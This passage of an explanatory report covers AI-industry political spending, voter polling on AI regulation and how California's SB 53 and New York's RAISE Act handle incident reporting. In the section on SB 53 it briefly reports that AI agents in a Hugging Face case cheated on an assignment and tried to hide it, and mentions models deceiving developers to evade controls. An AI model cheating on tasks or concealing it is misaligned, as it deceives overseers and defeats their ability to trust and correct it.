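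AI companies and investors funded political groups on both sides. Leading the Future, which opposes most state AI laws, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its largest backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Leading the Future chose Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, as its first target when he ran for Congress in Manhattan.

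The group targeted Bores as a warning to other legislators, but its ads attacked his past work for the data company Palantir and Palantir's contracts with immigration authorities. This suggests that the group's strategists did not expect to win votes by defending AI companies from regulation. It also means that a win or loss for such a group reveals little about what voters think of AI laws. Political groups also prefer to back candidates who are already likely to win, so a long list of victories is weak evidence that their money decided the elections.

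Attack ads may affect politicians more than voters. A legislator who expects millions of dollars in attack ads may drop a frontier bill even if the ads would have failed. Legislators also face pressure to regulate, especially in primaries. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (April 2026), a survey of 2,840 registered voters, found that 57% wanted significant regulation of AI, compared with 71% of those who had voted in the 2024 primaries.

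Klaassen and colleagues think the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight, but they don't expect it to end the patchwork of state laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and any bill needs either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both chambers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is unlikely to meet either requirement. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), Casar now calls a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. Democratic committee chairs can act sooner on oversight because they don't need the president's agreement to hold hearings or demand documents from companies.

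### Laws that bring more incidents to light

SB 53 and the RAISE Act may affect public opinion by changing which incidents people hear about. Until now, companies and victims have largely decided when the public hears about incidents, which is why Australians heard about the Medicare breach so late.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. By Sanders's account, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing. Because the 15 days start only at discovery, a report on a similar incident could arrive four weeks after it began.

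SB 53 may not require companies to report many alarming incidents. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face or in the Medicare breach. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to Axios, the agents in the Hugging Face case tried to hide their cheating. The test was not designed to provoke deception, so the case might qualify, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that cheating on an assignment doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

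The public may not see the reports either. California exempts them from its public records law, and starting in 2027 the office will publish only a yearly summary that combines the reports and leaves out company names. Such a summary is unlikely to be a focusing event. The law's other provisions are likely to produce more news. Employees can report dangers with some protection from retaliation, and the attorney general can sue a company that hides an incident, which would put the details in a court file.

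More reports would also make AI appear more dangerous even if the danger hadn't changed. When hospitals start counting infections, recorded infections rise before anyone knows whether more patients are ill. A jump in reported AI incidents in 2027 could come from worse models, better monitoring or the new duty to report. The accord's auditors could add to the count if companies let them publish what they find. To measure the public's reaction, pollsters will need to ask their questions before the first summaries appear.
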